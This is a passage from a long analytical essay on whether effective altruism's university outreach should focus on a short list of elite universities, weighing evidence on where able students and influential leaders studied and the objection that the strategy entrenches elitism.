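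Diminishing returns mattered little at most of the listed universities, though, because few had even two organisers.

The argument for a short list therefore depends on a scarcity of good organisers, or of staff to advise them. CEA told critics of the list that most focus universities had no Campus Specialist, so qualified applicants would have enough places to work.

The reply works for people who can move. A graduate willing to live anywhere should probably organise where their time achieves the most. But one reader noted that some good candidates could not or would not move to Britain or the United States, where sixteen of the seventeen universities were. Another proposed that CEA hire specialists at other universities case by case. Students have even less choice about where they organise. A second-year student at Ohio State cannot take a group to Harvard, so turning that student down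 does not help Harvard.

In *Hit me up if you go to Cornell University*, Birnbaum appealed for someone to start a group at Cornell, which had none. Birnbaum, an undergraduate who led the group at Chicago, offered to help. Plenty of knowledge and advice was available, but nobody at Cornell was using it. Reardon found the same shortage of people across his longer list of universities.

A shortage of advisers is a better argument for a short list of universities, because advisers can help a group anywhere by video call, and any time they spend on Ohio State could have gone to Harvard. CEA measured its groups work by how many highly engaged people it produced per full-time staff member. In early 2022 it was using this measure to compare its intensive programme with its lighter support, and it expected the result to help it decide whether to lengthen the list.

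That is the right comparison, but it may miss some benefits of supporting more universities. One member of CEA's groups team had started a group at a university in Chile with help from the accelerator programme, and doubted they could have had this career without that help. They also thought that returns at top universities diminish quickly, because only so many great organisers there need support. Each new group can train organisers and advisers, who are scarce.

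### Leading state universities

Lemien (2022), in *Should EA shift away (a bit) from elite universities?*, made the simplest proposal. The eight Ivy League universities have about 63,000 undergraduates. The eight largest universities in the American top 50, including Ohio State, Texas at Austin, Florida and UCLA, have about 287,000. Lemien guessed that Ohio State, with 46,000 undergraduates, had more students who were able enough and wanted to improve the world than Harvard, with 5,000.

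By these figures, suitable students would have to be about 4.6 times as common in the Ivy League as at the large universities for the two groups to have the same number. Lemien offered no evidence of how common they were, and said he had spent about half an hour on the post. He wanted only a modest change, in which the Ivy League would get perhaps 60% of resources if it was currently getting 80%, and suggested CEA could start with a trial at a couple of large universities. CEA's groups team was already giving about half of its attention to groups outside the focus universities.

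One of Bergman's readers wanted organised outreach at the leading public university of nearly every American state. This reader thought that private universities select students from the whole country, but only among people who can afford them or are willing to compete for a place, while public universities select within each state. The University of Texas at Austin is about ten times the size of Rice, the best private university in Texas, and costs a Texan about $40,000 less. Many bright Texans therefore never enter the national competition that CEA's list relies on. Someone with an SAT score of about 1580 replied to Bergman's post that they had chosen Maryland over a higher-ranked university because Maryland waived the cost.

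The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a similar account. At 15 he had a perfect SAT score and a paper in a major conference, and all five of Bergman's universities rejected him. He taught at MIT before moving to Austin, where almost every year he meets undergraduates he would have been thrilled to have at MIT. One professor's impression can't show how common such students are, but he can compare students at the two universities from experience.

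Supporting groups at honours colleges is the most practical version of the proposal, since these colleges bring many strong students together in one place. A reader of the Campus Specialist launch announcement who had studied at both Penn State and Princeton said Penn State's honours college had similar SAT scores to Princeton and about half as many undergraduates. That made it larger than Swarthmore, which was on CEA's list. Another reader recommended Florida and Minnesota, which attract many winners of a national scholarship competition.

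The same reader pointed to Goldman Sachs. In 2017 its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, told students at Macaulay Honors College, a public college in New York, that the bank would stop recruiting only from the same 30 or 40 schools. He said this was not charity but "pure selfish, naked self-interest". CEA's list was about half as long as the one Goldman was expanding. A large bank needs to recruit from more campuses than a small movement does, but Goldman also had a strong incentive to learn where talented students were.

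### Universities outside the United States and Britain

A reader of the launch announcement concluded that a list made up almost entirely of American and British universities sets a higher bar for students from other countries, because it is usually harder to attend a university abroad than one at home. A talented French or German student must win and pay for a place abroad before CEA's intensive support can reach them, while an equally talented British student only has to get into a university at home.

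This reader suggested ETH Zurich, Toronto, the National University of Singapore, Copenhagen, Melbourne, British Columbia and Sweden's Karolinska Institute, where many students speak excellent English. The reader first claimed that world rankings favour English-speaking countries, but withdrew this after finding that American and British universities did at least as well in the Shanghai ranking as in the others. The argument about access doesn't depend on that claim. One commenter counted recent Fields medallists and found that almost all took their first degree outside the United States, which suggests that a list of American universities misses much of the best mathematical talent.

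Some groups in other countries had done well without being on the list. One reader pointed to the groups at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and Erasmus University in Rotterdam, whose organisers might never have thought of applying for a CEA job. CEA replied that it already supported the Norwegian group through a grant to the national organisation, and that applicants could come from any university. But it would still have expected anyone it hired to move to a focus university, leaving the groups where they had shown their ability.

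Outside the United States, a list of universities may also be too crude. Universities in many countries admit students to a particular course, so one with a modest overall rank can have an outstanding intake in one subject. One commenter knew someone who had chosen the better department at a lower-ranked university, and later found that EA organisations and immigration officials both counted the choice against them. The commenter wanted CEA to combine departmental rankings and publish the weights it used. Another replied that overall rank was probably the best guide for student groups, especially in the United States, where most undergraduates apply to the whole university and choose a subject later.

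### Do the most exceptional students cluster?

Bergman's high scorers may be too broad a group to be relevant. If a few people do most of the good, CEA should care about students who stand out nationally, and an SAT score of 1560 does not identify them. One critic of Bergman's post knew roughly forty people who had attended training camps for academic Olympiads or reached the finals of research contests, and all but one or two were at top-ten universities.

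The critic estimated that 5,000 to 10,000 American students, across four year groups, were good at something on a national level. This assumes about ten academic fields, one or two ways to excel in each field, and 500 people at the top in each of those ways. Famous universities could admit most of a group that size, but not everyone with a very high test score.

Suppose the bar in the invented example were higher, so that 2% of the elite college's students cleared it but only 0.1% of the state university's. The elite college would have 120 such students and the state university 40. Lemien's argument from size would then fail, because the elite college's density of such students would be twenty times the state university's, while the state university is less than seven times as large.

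This is the best reply to the case for breadth, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from forty acquaintances, who are not a representative sample, since people at top universities mostly know others at top universities. The pattern is still plausible, because admissions officers can see national prizes that SAT scores don't reflect. But prizes won at 17 are only a rough guide to later achievement, and readers' tallies of where leading computer scientists and company founders studied showed a much wider spread.

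How much this matters depends on which people the movement needs. Olympiad results may be a sensible guide for mathematical research. One of Bergman's readers thought that EA already had many analytical people and was short of communicators and organisers, whose skills a maths medal does little to identify. CEA also wanted future politicians and philanthropists. Education Next (2025) summarises two studies that found graduates of a few elite universities hold a disproportionate share of leading positions, so targeting a list of universities may reach influential people even where it misses the ablest.

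### A failed group at the University of Mississippi

Marcel D, who commented on Lemien's proposal, had tried organising at the University of Mississippi, a large, less selective university with roughly 20,000 undergraduates. He started a group there the semester before the pandemic and spent five to ten hours a week on it for most of that semester.

The organiser put up fliers, messaged student group chats, ran a stall and held information sessions. He got the group into the honours college's newsletter and spoke to classes with 150 to 200 students in total. The university paid for pizza. He submitted an article to a student publication because its editor promised to attend a discussion in return. About half of the regulars came from clubs he approached, especially debate. He never found a co-organiser who stayed, and attendance fell in the second semester.

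He had heard that students at more prestigious universities joined in with little encouragement and that some volunteered to help. He guessed that students inclined towards EA were five to twenty times as common there as at most middle-tier universities. He also doubted that an organiser reaches five times as many people on a campus five times the size, because a large university has more clubs competing for attention and an organiser there doesn't have proportionately more friends to invite. Another commenter reported something similar from Singapore, where the national EA group would have helped any secondary school, but only one, an elite school, had ever formed a chapter.

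Marcel D acknowledged the limits of his experience as evidence. He may not have been a good organiser, he was busy with his thesis, and the pandemic began in the group's second semester. He did not know about introductory fellowships or retreats, which successful groups relied on. His impression of elite campuses came from other people's stories, and people may tell fewer stories about groups that fail there. Stanford's group also struggled, shrinking to one active member after 2016.

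Most advocates of breadth are also not thinking of places like the University of Mississippi. Marcel D himself thought that several universities with more than 30,000 undergraduates were probably good places to organise. His account is a reason not to choose campuses by size alone, but it is weak evidence about how a group would do at Austin or at an honours college with an organiser who knows the usual methods.

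### Sympathetic students who had not heard of EA

*Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA yet* (Caviola, Morrisey and Lewis, 2022) surveyed 1,045 students at New York University (NYU) over two days in April 2022 to measure how many might be receptive to EA. NYU was on neither of CEA's lists. Excluding students who rushed or failed an attention check left 938 responses.

About 41% of students said they had heard of effective altruism (EA), but only 7.4% could explain it. The researchers then gave everyone a one-page introduction and asked what they thought of it. They counted students as highly sympathetic if they scored at least 5 out of 7 on each of four measures: agreement with the ideas, interest in learning more, a focus on effectiveness, and "expansive altruism", or concern for others beyond one's own circle. Eighty-three students (8.8% of the sample) met this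 standard, and only 14.5% of them had clearly known what EA was before reading the introduction.

From this, Caviola and colleagues estimated that about 3,800 of NYU's roughly 50,000 students would be very sympathetic to EA but did not know of it. That includes students whose answers suggested they might have heard of EA. Without them, the estimate is about 3,100.

The survey gives some support to the view that sympathy for EA is widely spread. Students with higher SAT scores were more likely to have heard of EA, but no more likely to agree with it. About 12% of the NYU students scored 5 or more on both personality measures, compared with 14% in an earlier online sample of the American public and 81% of people already involved in EA. The samples differ, so the two-point gap means little, but NYU, a selective university, evidently did not have an unusual concentration of people with these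 values. This is hard to reconcile with Marcel D's guess, unless students at prestigious universities differ mainly in being more willing to act on their values.

The survey is weakest on students' willingness to act. Nearly 63% said they could imagine giving 10% of their income to effective charities, a figure the researchers found completely implausible. About 27% said they wanted an EA newsletter, but only 2.3% clicked on the link, and at most two people signed up. The survey's introduction presented the case for EA without any criticism. Two thirds of participants came through referral links from other students, who earned money for recruiting them, though the sample matched NYU's student body fairly well by gender and subject.

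One reader commented on the results that if 5% of highly sympathetic students would take major action, the movement had reached about an eighth of its potential recruits at the top 40 English-speaking universities, but if fewer than 1% would, it had already reached most of them. At NYU, 5% of the 3,800 unreached students would be 190 people, and 1% would be 38. Even 38 could be enough to justify one organiser by CEA's arithmetic, because if they stay about four years each, nine or ten arrive every year, and the organiser would need to win over only one of them.

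This does not show that NYU is a better place for that organiser than a university on CEA's list. Another researcher, Emma Abele, questioned about 100 students in person at each of several campuses. At Stanford 17% were familiar with EA, at Brown 16%, at the London School of Economics 13%, at Chicago 6% and at Columbia 3%. All five were focus universities, where an organiser could still have found plenty of students who had never heard of EA.

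## The objection that the strategy entrenches elitism

Some critics would oppose focusing on a short list of universities even if they agreed that graduates of Harvard and Oxford have far more influence than other people. They think courting these students is unfair, or that it harms the movement's judgement, its choice of staff or its reputation. They often group these complaints together as elitism, but a longer list would help with only some of them.

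The word "elitism" causes confusion because it covers several different practices. One commenter on a forum essay about elitism was happy for the movement to look for the brightest people, but not to favour those who had got into selective institutions, since family money and luck also help people get in. In *What's the justification for EA being so elitist?*, Pinsent (2023) asked for the best case for elitism so that he could criticise it. A reader replied that ignoring fantastic people from state universities and overpaying staff were very different problems.

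David M, who objected to large funding gaps between universities, thought some defences of those gaps were more elitist than others. He thought it more elitist to say that top universities sort students accurately by intelligence than to say only that their graduates will become influential, which blames a society that rewards famous names. The Centre for Effective Altruism made the milder claim when it defined "top universities" by their graduates' influence, while Zabel made the stronger one in a remark about an unmatched density of "extremely gifted people".

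### More advantages for people who already have them

The simplest complaint is about fairness. In one forum argument, a commenter said the real choice was whether to spend money on outreach in more places or on already advantaged students, who were given expensive retreats and pay so high that some felt uncomfortable about it. The commenter said nobody was really choosing between a group at Oxford and one at Oxford Brookes, the less selective university in the same city.

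Columbia was on both of CEA's lists, and a former president of its EA group has described this support. Three months after he got involved, as a first-year student, the movement flew him to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat. He then led the group for a year, for pay he later called outrageous, while students who ran other clubs were unpaid. He later resigned and left the movement. He believed that most EA organisers came from wealthy families, so paying them removed few obstacles, and he suggested paying only those who needed it.

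Open Philanthropy's decision to stop paying new undergraduate organisers addressed part of this complaint, but disadvantaged students who could not afford to organise unpaid. A forum commenter from a low-income family recalled that student clubs once ran on small budgets without help from outside the university, and acknowledged that this had been harder for students like him. Pay based on need would avoid both problems, though somebody would have to check students' finances.

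Defenders of the short list reply that fairness between students is the wrong test. DavidNash, a commenter in Pinsent's discussion, argued that EA exists for its beneficiaries (the poorest people in the world, animals and future beings) and should choose whatever helps them most, even if this is worse for people interested in EA. He also thought it right to ask the most of people with the most privilege.

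Another forum member, who had not attended an elite university but felt exceptionally lucky in other ways, made a similar case in terms of luck. The writer thought that lucky people find it easier to care about strangers because their own families are safe, and that elite universities are a good place to find such people. On this view, recruiting there is a judgement about what students could do from their position, and doesn't imply that they deserve it or are worth more than anyone else. The writer wanted a much wider range of people to feel welcome in the movement than the group it spends scarce money to find.

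The argument from luck is more robust than Zabel's argument from talent. If elite universities admitted students largely for their parents' money, Zabel's argument would be weaker, but the luck argument would still support recruiting rich and well-connected students. However, the luck argument works only if recruits later use their advantages to help others. Recruits enjoy the flights and retreats immediately, while the people they are meant to help may wait decades and will get nothing if the recruits lose interest.

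Joris, speaking for himself and not for CEA, regretted that so few people have such influence but still wanted to reach them. He thought that most of the world's talented and altruistic people might never get a chance to act on their motivations because of poverty, poor education or lack of opportunity. Many EA projects try to change that, but he did not think his team should, at least not directly. He felt better about the pilot because CEA's general support already reached hundreds of organisers and his team was looking for things in the pilot that other groups could use.

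A longer list of universities would be fairer to students at Ohio State, but it would not help the people Joris was describing, most of whom will never attend a university where anyone is considering starting an EA group.

### Distance from the problems

One commenter on the elitism essay thought it had missed the biggest disadvantage. If a movement recruits from the elite, the people who decide how to help the world are those who least need help and know least about what the world's problems feel like. They may overlook important problems or choose bad solutions. Worse, they may judge the solutions by bad criteria and never notice their mistakes.

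One participant, asked what the movement could do about this, suggested recruiting from the least represented communities instead of elite universities. The participant also suggested giving more weight to whether local people help run a project, and working more through governments and public debate. They guessed, without having checked, that the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator many members follow, already involved local people a lot.

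In a comment on Lemien's proposal, Minh Nguyen pointed to the movement's 2020 survey, in which over a third of respondents came from Oxford, Cambridge or another top-20 university. He thought such a narrow group might work well for a company that only wants to make money, but not for EA, whose members have to work out which problems matter. People closer to a problem, he argued, may see a case for it that others miss. He also found it odd that a movement so interested in neglected opportunities would settle for the 1% of institutions that happened to respond first.

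One reply is that a group's habits matter more than its membership. A commenter imagined a group whose members test their ideas with the people they want to help and ask them about their priorities without prompting the answers. Such a group could recruit from only 10 or 20 universities without its solutions getting worse. A much more diverse group could still fall into groupthink if everyone read the same material and gave to the same charities. This is plausible, but little in the introductory fellowship would put participants in contact with the people they want to help.

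The objection is strongest for global poverty, because people in poverty could join the movement, unlike animals and future people. Which countries the movement recruits in matters far more than how many American universities it includes. A student at Ohio State may have grown up with less money than one at Harvard, but hardly knows more about living in a village without clean water. The groups in Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Vietnam that Open Philanthropy's fellowship supported are a better answer, even if university students in those countries are also better off than most people there.

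In January 2026 a commenter returned to Pinsent's discussion to ask why the movement did not simply recruit its beneficiaries, and whether EA's ideas were really impossible to explain to ordinary people.

### Who stays after the introductory course

Geoffrey Miller had already given a discouraging answer in the same discussion. He had taught a course on the psychology of effective altruism four times at a large American state university. Most students struggled with ideas such as scope sensitivity, which means caring more about a problem when it affects more people. He thought three to five of about 80 students could compete for EA research jobs or do public outreach well. He attributed this mostly to intelligence and concluded that some "cognitive elitism" was justified.

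Miller did not think this justified focusing on elite universities. Like Lemien, he suspected that a large state university might have more very bright students than Harvard.

Pinsent asked whether Miller was mistaking an aptitude for EA ideas for intelligence, and Miller accepted this as a legitimate concern. He had judged his students by their essays, their contributions to discussion and his general knowledge of the university's test scores, so some of those he rated as bright may just have taken to the material. If so, a group that looks for quick learners will tend to pick people who already think like its members.

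Another forum writer, who had avoided the EA group at university because it seemed to be trying too hard, used two invented students to describe how this could happen. Alice has met many persuasive people with strange ideas. At her first session she questions the assumptions, and the organisers thank her and carry on as if she had said nothing. Bob doesn't know what to do with his life and is delighted to find people who do. An organiser who wants more highly engaged people will spend time on Bob, while Alice leaves without anyone finding out why.

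Each group loses only a few people like Alice, but because the groups all lose the same kind of person, the movement slowly becomes less critical. The writer thought this especially harmful because leading members had listed the ability to set priorities as one of the skills EA most lacked, ranking it above technical expertise in AI.

The former president of Columbia's effective altruism group thought he had done something like this. At the end of an introductory fellowship, he asked the five participants which problem was most pressing. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety, although neither of those two had any background in AI. He encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three.

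He also criticized retreats. At the one he attended, nearly everyone he spoke to considered AI safety the most important cause. He had no time to look up counterarguments and felt that disagreeing would make him stand out. He came home convinced and took several months to change his mind. Afterwards he noticed that people at EA events rewarded him for saying he cared about AI safety, but expected him to justify himself if he said he did not.

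This is one person's experience, and he admitted to writing in a more aggressive tone than he had planned. He learned about other groups by talking to organisers at selective American universities. He also suspected he was overestimating the influence of discussion leaders, because most people who become deeply involved held similar views beforehand. A reader objected that Alice and Bob were pure speculation, and that one could just as easily imagine a sceptic who loves EA and an aimless student who joins some other club.

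In a footnote to its pilot announcement, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) acknowledged that organisers had sometimes been overzealous but thought groups were now "pretty far from that world". It wants the pilot groups to teach principles instead of promoting one cause, and hopes that at least two will become models of good reasoning. It also asked organisers not to pursue its numerical targets naively. Besides the eight highly engaged people a year, CEA wants each group to have at least 50 students complete the introductory course and to send 15 to 20 members to conferences. An organiser would struggle to notice that the group had driven away its best critic, but could easily see whether it had met these targets.

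Adding universities would not solve this and might make it worse. The writer who invented Alice and Bob worried that some groups were run by people who had known about EA for less than a year, and rapid expansion would require more such people. Close mentoring from someone experienced might help, but that is easier to provide for ten groups than for two hundred.

### Hiring from familiar circles

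When CEA announced the Campus Specialist programme in 2021, a reader worried that its early choices would become permanent, and that employing people at a few universities might make CEA unrepresentative of a global movement. The reader already suspected that CEA hired largely through personal networks at universities near its headquarters, and thought that keeping a small elite in place as the movement grew could be disastrous.

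A commenter pointed out that CEA's representative had answered the reader's other questions at length, but not the one about representativeness. CEA later said that of about 18 new full-time staff in the previous year, about 14 had applied through an open round. It also encouraged promising people it knew to apply, and sometimes shaped a job around an exceptional candidate. The figures don't show how many of the people hired through open rounds CEA already knew.

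Another commenter defended hiring through networks, arguing that every founder does it and that graduates of Harvard, Yale, Princeton and Stanford have an advantage in every industry. The commenter said these graduates are often very able, but also share a culture and a way of communicating that make it easier to trust one another. The commenter thought this mattered as much as ability in founding teams and leadership, and guessed that virtually all successful movements had leaders with a common culture.

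That defence is reasonable for choosing the first five people in a new organisation, but less convincing for a programme meant to supply the movement with members for decades. People who easily trust one another may also share blind spots, and newcomers who could point these out will find it harder to get in.

The essay on elitism favoured elite backgrounds for senior staff and co-founders but not for entry-level jobs, on the grounds that differences in competence matter less there. A commenter who had not attended an elite university objected that, if the top jobs go to people from elite institutions, talented young people from elsewhere should make their names outside the movement before joining it. The commenter also thought that a university background is more useful for judging junior applicants than senior ones, because an employer choosing an intern has little else to go on, whereas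 someone in mid-career has a record.

A staff member at Rethink Priorities thought employers could learn very little from an applicant's elite background. The organisation had screened perhaps 10,000 applicants for more than 50 positions, and he had noticed no link between attending a famous university and doing well in its tests or jobs. After a colleague doubted this, the staff member checked the backgrounds of the 41 people in the research and executive teams. Thirteen (32%) had studied or done postdoctoral work at a top-25 university, as had 5 of the 12 managers. In the movement's 2019 survey, about 22% of respondents had attended a top-20 university. He conceded that his count might undercut his point. The comparison doesn't settle the question, because the numbers are small, the definitions differ slightly and there is no data on applicants.

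The movement's social circles may now form before university. A 34th Street (2026) article on EA students at the University of Pennsylvania, one of the pilot universities, described a new cohort who had attended summer camps linked to the movement while still at school and then joined EA clubs at college. Recruiters who start with a short list of universities and meet such students will be reaching the same circles a second time.

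Adding universities to the list would do more to answer this complaint than other complaints about elitism, because students at more universities would get the introductions and references that lead to jobs. Nguyen noticed that several universities outside the usual elite were among the most common in the movement's survey, and he took this as evidence that unusually good outreach can change who joins. But organisations would still have to hire students from the added universities.

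### Prestige, money and status seekers

A commenter in Pinsent's discussion thought that elite universities select for the wrong character as well as for intelligence. In the commenter's view, students at these universities often got in by jumping through well-defined hoops for social status, so giving money to people with impressive CVs often means giving it to status seekers. The commenter suspected that this mindset had contributed to the movement's part in the race to build advanced AI and to the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, an MIT graduate and major EA donor.

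The evidence for this is mostly impressionistic. The commenter quoted a 2014 essay by a former Yale teacher, who found many of his students gifted and driven but "anxious, timid, and lost". The essay describes Ivy League students in general, and those who join an EA group may be unusual. One famous fraud by an MIT graduate is also weak evidence about other elite graduates.

The essay on elitism argued more modestly that selection by prestigious institutions favours ambition and a desire for power but not altruism, and may count against people who take risks. It added that the movement could correct for this by testing recruits for altruism, and that people who choose EA are partly self-selected.

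That second safeguard weakens as the rewards grow. A student who comes to a group that offers only discussion is probably interested in the ideas. If the group can also offer flights, paid work and introductions to powerful people, organisers can't tell as easily whether a student is interested in the ideas.

Several people in Pinsent's discussion replied that EA jobs are a poor choice for anyone who wants money. One had taken a pay cut of about three quarters to work in the movement, and another said that several of his organisation's best staff had made similar sacrifices. This is a good answer for experienced professionals but a weaker one for undergraduates, who would usually have run a different club for free otherwise.

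Status is a harder problem because elite universities already promise it. The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* notes that Harvard advertises itself as "developing leaders who make a difference globally", and that EA claims to know how to make that difference. A student can easily want to do good and also want to be the kind of person who saves the world.

Some recruiters think students' desire for status is useful. Rutger Bregman's School for Moral Ambition, which began outside EA, presents doing good as the ambitious choice and aims at elite students who might otherwise become consultants. If status seekers end up doing valuable work, their motives may not matter much. The danger is that someone who came for the prestige has a reason to choose a prestigious option over a more useful one.

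Students at state universities can also want status, so expanding to more universities would not remove the problem. Reducing the rewards would help more, and effective altruism has moved toward this since 2022.

### The movement's reputation

The essay on elitism raised the concern that EA would become known as a movement "only for the elite". That could put off recruits, and existing members might lose heart if they kept hearing that a select few could achieve far more than they could. Marcel D, who had struggled to build a group in Mississippi, thought it worth recruiting students from a wider range of backgrounds even if the only benefit was to make EA seem less elitist.

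If the strategy's assumptions are right, every student put off EA at a favoured university is a bigger loss than one put off elsewhere. Someone who had helped to run EA groups in Cambridge since 2015 recalled a fair for new students at which people at a nearby stall overheard about ten groups of three calling EA a cult. Between 2,000 and 3,000 people passed that day, so this was only about 1% of them. A reader saw no reason to change useful methods because of "a few sarcastic teenagers". The organiser replied that these teenagers were at a leading university and that many of them would go on to be influential in politics and business. CEA had chosen Cambridge for that reason.

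Much of what repels students has little to do with which university they attend. The writer who invented Alice and Bob disliked organisers who read from scripts or recorded details of private conversations in a database without asking. A group at any university could stop doing these things. The former president of Columbia's effective altruism group had heard that it was a cult before he joined. Later he was sure that the student newspaper would publish an attack if it found out how much he was earning.

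Critics outside the movement tend to see elite universities as the source of its faults. Jacobin's *Elite Universities Gave Us Effective Altruism, the Dumbest Idea of the Century* (2023) attributes EA to "elite arrogance and naivete" in the English-speaking world and to support from billionaires such as Bankman-Fried, and accuses the movement of producing intellectual defences of inequality. It criticises EA's ideas and the institutions behind them, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Recruiting at a wider range of universities would be unlikely to satisfy a critic who thinks the ideas themselves serve the rich.

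In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, a study of 4,836 online texts, Gleiberman (2023) argues that the movement has always addressed two audiences. The public and new recruits hear mainly about global poverty, while a core of committed members cares most about AI and other threats to humanity's future. In Gleiberman's account, recruitment leads people from the first group to the second. The movement's leaders were not keeping the difference secret, since they have complained in public that people wrongly equate EA with donations to poverty charities. But the account does suggest that recruiting at more universities would bring in more kinds of people while the committed core could go on setting the agenda.

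Joel Tan, a colleague of Pinsent's, thought the deeper problem was political. He believed that the most important things happen through political power, which a movement that can't win popular support will find hard to gain and hold. The writer who defended recruiting lucky people doubted that EA was suited to mass mobilisation, because its message is complicated and important points get lost when it spreads widely. Another commenter thought the right audience depended on the goal. In animal welfare, an organisation that promotes meat substitutes sensibly looks for entrepreneurs and tissue engineers, while campaigners for veganism need a wide audience.

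If Tan is right, the debate about which universities to support is mostly irrelevant, because even the undergraduates at all eight of Lemien's large universities combined are a tiny fraction of American voters.

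## Whether elite graduates have more influence, and why

The disagreement over the short list is partly about values, but it is also about three factual questions: whether graduates of elite universities have more influence than other graduates, whether extra support for EA groups at those universities produced more than it would have elsewhere, and whether that support changed who went into AI safety. Economists and sociologists have studied only the first question in any depth. Their evidence is about graduates in general, few of whom had any contact with an EA group.

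### Where national leaders studied

*Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023) counted American leaders who had attended the twelve "Ivy-Plus" universities (the Ivy League, Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago). Fewer than one American in 200 goes to any of them. *Elitist Britain 2025* (Holt-White, Latham and colleagues, 2025) found that 21% of people in Britain's most influential jobs had gone to Oxford or Cambridge, compared with less than 1% of the population.

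| Position | Universities counted | Share who attended |
|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court justices appointed in the past 50 years | Ivy-Plus | About 75% |
| US senators | Ivy-Plus | About 25% |
| Chief executives of Fortune 500 companies | Ivy-Plus | Over 10% |
| Senior judges, UK | Oxford and Cambridge | 75% |
| Permanent secretaries (heads of UK government departments) | Oxford and Cambridge | 66% |
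| Diplomats, UK | Oxford and Cambridge | 44% |
| Senior think tank staff, UK | Oxford and Cambridge | 37% |
| Trade union leaders, UK | Oxford and Cambridge | 2% |

Comparing leaders with the whole population exaggerates the advantage, because many people never go to university. Bleemer and Rothstein (2026), in *The Meritocratic Consensus and Stratification in Higher Education*, put the Ivy League's share of first-year students at American four-year colleges at 0.9%. If the other four Ivy-Plus universities together have half as many first-year students as the Ivy League, all twelve have about 1.35%. They would then produce chief executives at about seven times the rate of four-year colleges as a whole, and senators at about eighteen times. These ratios are probably still somewhat high, because the Ivy League had a larger share of students when today's leaders were young.

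The largest study of this kind, by Jonathan Wai and colleagues (2024), covers many more professions. It examined about 26,000 "extraordinary achievers", including members of Congress, chief executives, bestselling writers and winners of Nobel and Pulitzer prizes. AEI's *Employers Should Drop Hiring Preferences for “Elite 34” Colleges* (2024) reports that more than half had attended one of 34 colleges, whose graduates make up less than 1% of Americans. *When students and parents hear “elite,” they often think it means “selective”*, on the admissions adviser's blog collegeapplicationguy, puts the share at 54%, and Harvard's alone at 16%.

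The 34 colleges include all thirteen American universities on CEA's 2021 list, plus 21 that CEA left out, such as Michigan, Cornell and New York University. Apart from Harvard, the colleges average a little over 1% of the achievers each. The study therefore supports choosing Harvard, but the total for the group doesn't show which of the other 33 belong on a short list.

Sternberg, in *How and Why Wai and His Colleagues Reach*, had already objected that Wai's earlier work had no comparison group. He also pointed to a 2010 *U.S. News* ranking of colleges by number of graduates in Congress. UCLA, which is not one of the 34, came fourth, after Harvard, Stanford and Yale.

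### State governments and local law firms

Smarick (2025), in *The Surprising Role of Public Universities in Forging America's Leaders*, got a very different result by counting state-level leaders. He had spent much of the previous 15 years in state government and thought researchers were overlooking it. He looked up where governors, state legislative leaders, attorneys general, education chiefs, state supreme court justices and the top lawyers at each state's leading firms had studied.

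These people were more likely to have attended public universities than private ones, usually in the state where they worked. The 49 governors with degrees had graduated from 46 different colleges. The flagship (leading public) universities of Arkansas, Mississippi and Wyoming had each educated more of the leaders on his list than Stanford or Princeton had. A volunteer had struggled to keep an EA group going at Mississippi's flagship.

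Geography explains much of the pattern. In 18 states, none of the public officials had an Ivy-Plus undergraduate degree, while in California and Connecticut nearly half did.

Smarick counts leaders, but an organiser who has time for only a few dozen conversations needs to know the odds for each student. State legislative leaders were seven times as likely to have attended a flagship as an Ivy-Plus university. But flagships enrol 15.2% of first-year students at four-year colleges, about eleven times the Ivy-Plus share of roughly 1.35%. On these figures, an Ivy-Plus student is about 1.6 times as likely as a flagship student to lead a state legislature. That advantage is tiny compared with the one for the Senate, and an organiser at a flagship could easily make up for it by finding the students who are active in politics.

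Smarick also objects that researchers define success in ways that favour elite universities. Wai's categories include World Economic Forum attendees and Harvard faculty, nearly half of whom have Harvard degrees. The categories also include members of Congress but not governors. Smarick suspects, too, that elite graduates choose people like themselves. For example, Supreme Court justices with Ivy-Plus law degrees hire significantly more clerks with such degrees than other justices do. He accepts that critics could also object to his own choice of positions.

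Which jobs count as influential depends on a movement's aims. CEA wanted graduates who would shape national and global affairs, so the counts of senators and senior civil servants are more relevant to its aims. Smarick's counts would be more useful to a campaign to change state laws.

### Prizewinners and company founders

In 2022, EA Forum members made their own counts of where people had earned their undergraduate degrees, while debating whether the most able students cluster at famous universities.

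| Group | Number | Top US universities | Other US universities | Outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields medallists since 2002 (mathematics) | 22 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Turing Award winners over 20 years (computer science) | 32 | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| Founders of companies worth over $10 billion | 97 | 19 | 32 | 46 |

For the Turing Award and the founders, "top" means the ten highest-ranked American universities. The only American-educated Fields medallist went to Harvard. Three of the ten Turing Award winners from outside the United States had studied at Oxford or Cambridge, but none of the founders had. Fields medallists who studied at Oxford or Cambridge were not counted separately.

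Ten universities educated 27% of the Turing Award winners who took their first degree in the United States and 37% of the founders who did, far more than their share of students. Even so, an excellent EA group at every top American university could not have reached most of the winners and founders. The person who compiled the counts thought they were "pretty spread out", but concentrated enough to justify considerable focus on top American universities.

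The samples are small, and most of the winners studied decades ago. Concentration may be growing among younger founders, since half of those under 35 in the United States had been at MIT or Stanford. Another participant suggested that the Stanford name might help a founder succeed. If so, the count would partly measure the effect of the name and would be a poor guide to where talented people enrol.

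### Students who turned down elite colleges

Universities choose students for many of the same qualities that employers reward. NBER's *On the Payoff to Attending an Elite College* explains that students at selective colleges would probably earn more than average wherever they went. A simple comparison of Harvard graduates with Ohio State graduates mixes this selection effect with anything Harvard does for its students.

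*Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College* (Dale and Krueger, 2002) tried to separate the effect of a college from the qualities of its students by matching students who had applied to similar colleges and received similar decisions. For example, two students might both get into Yale and Penn State, and then one enrols at Yale and the other at Penn State. Yale's admissions officers judged both good enough to admit, so a later difference in their earnings is more likely to come from the colleges. In surveys of people who had started college in the 1970s, those who went to the more selective college earned about the same as their matches.

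The main weakness of the comparison is that students don't choose between offers at random. Someone who turns down Yale may be unusually confident in their prospects, or have a good reason to think the name won't matter in their career. In that case the comparison would understate what Yale adds.

A follow-up, *Estimating the Return to College Selectivity over the Career*, replaced self-reported earnings with Social Security records and added students who entered college in 1989. Chetty and colleagues count Dale and Krueger's later work among the studies that found little effect on earnings.

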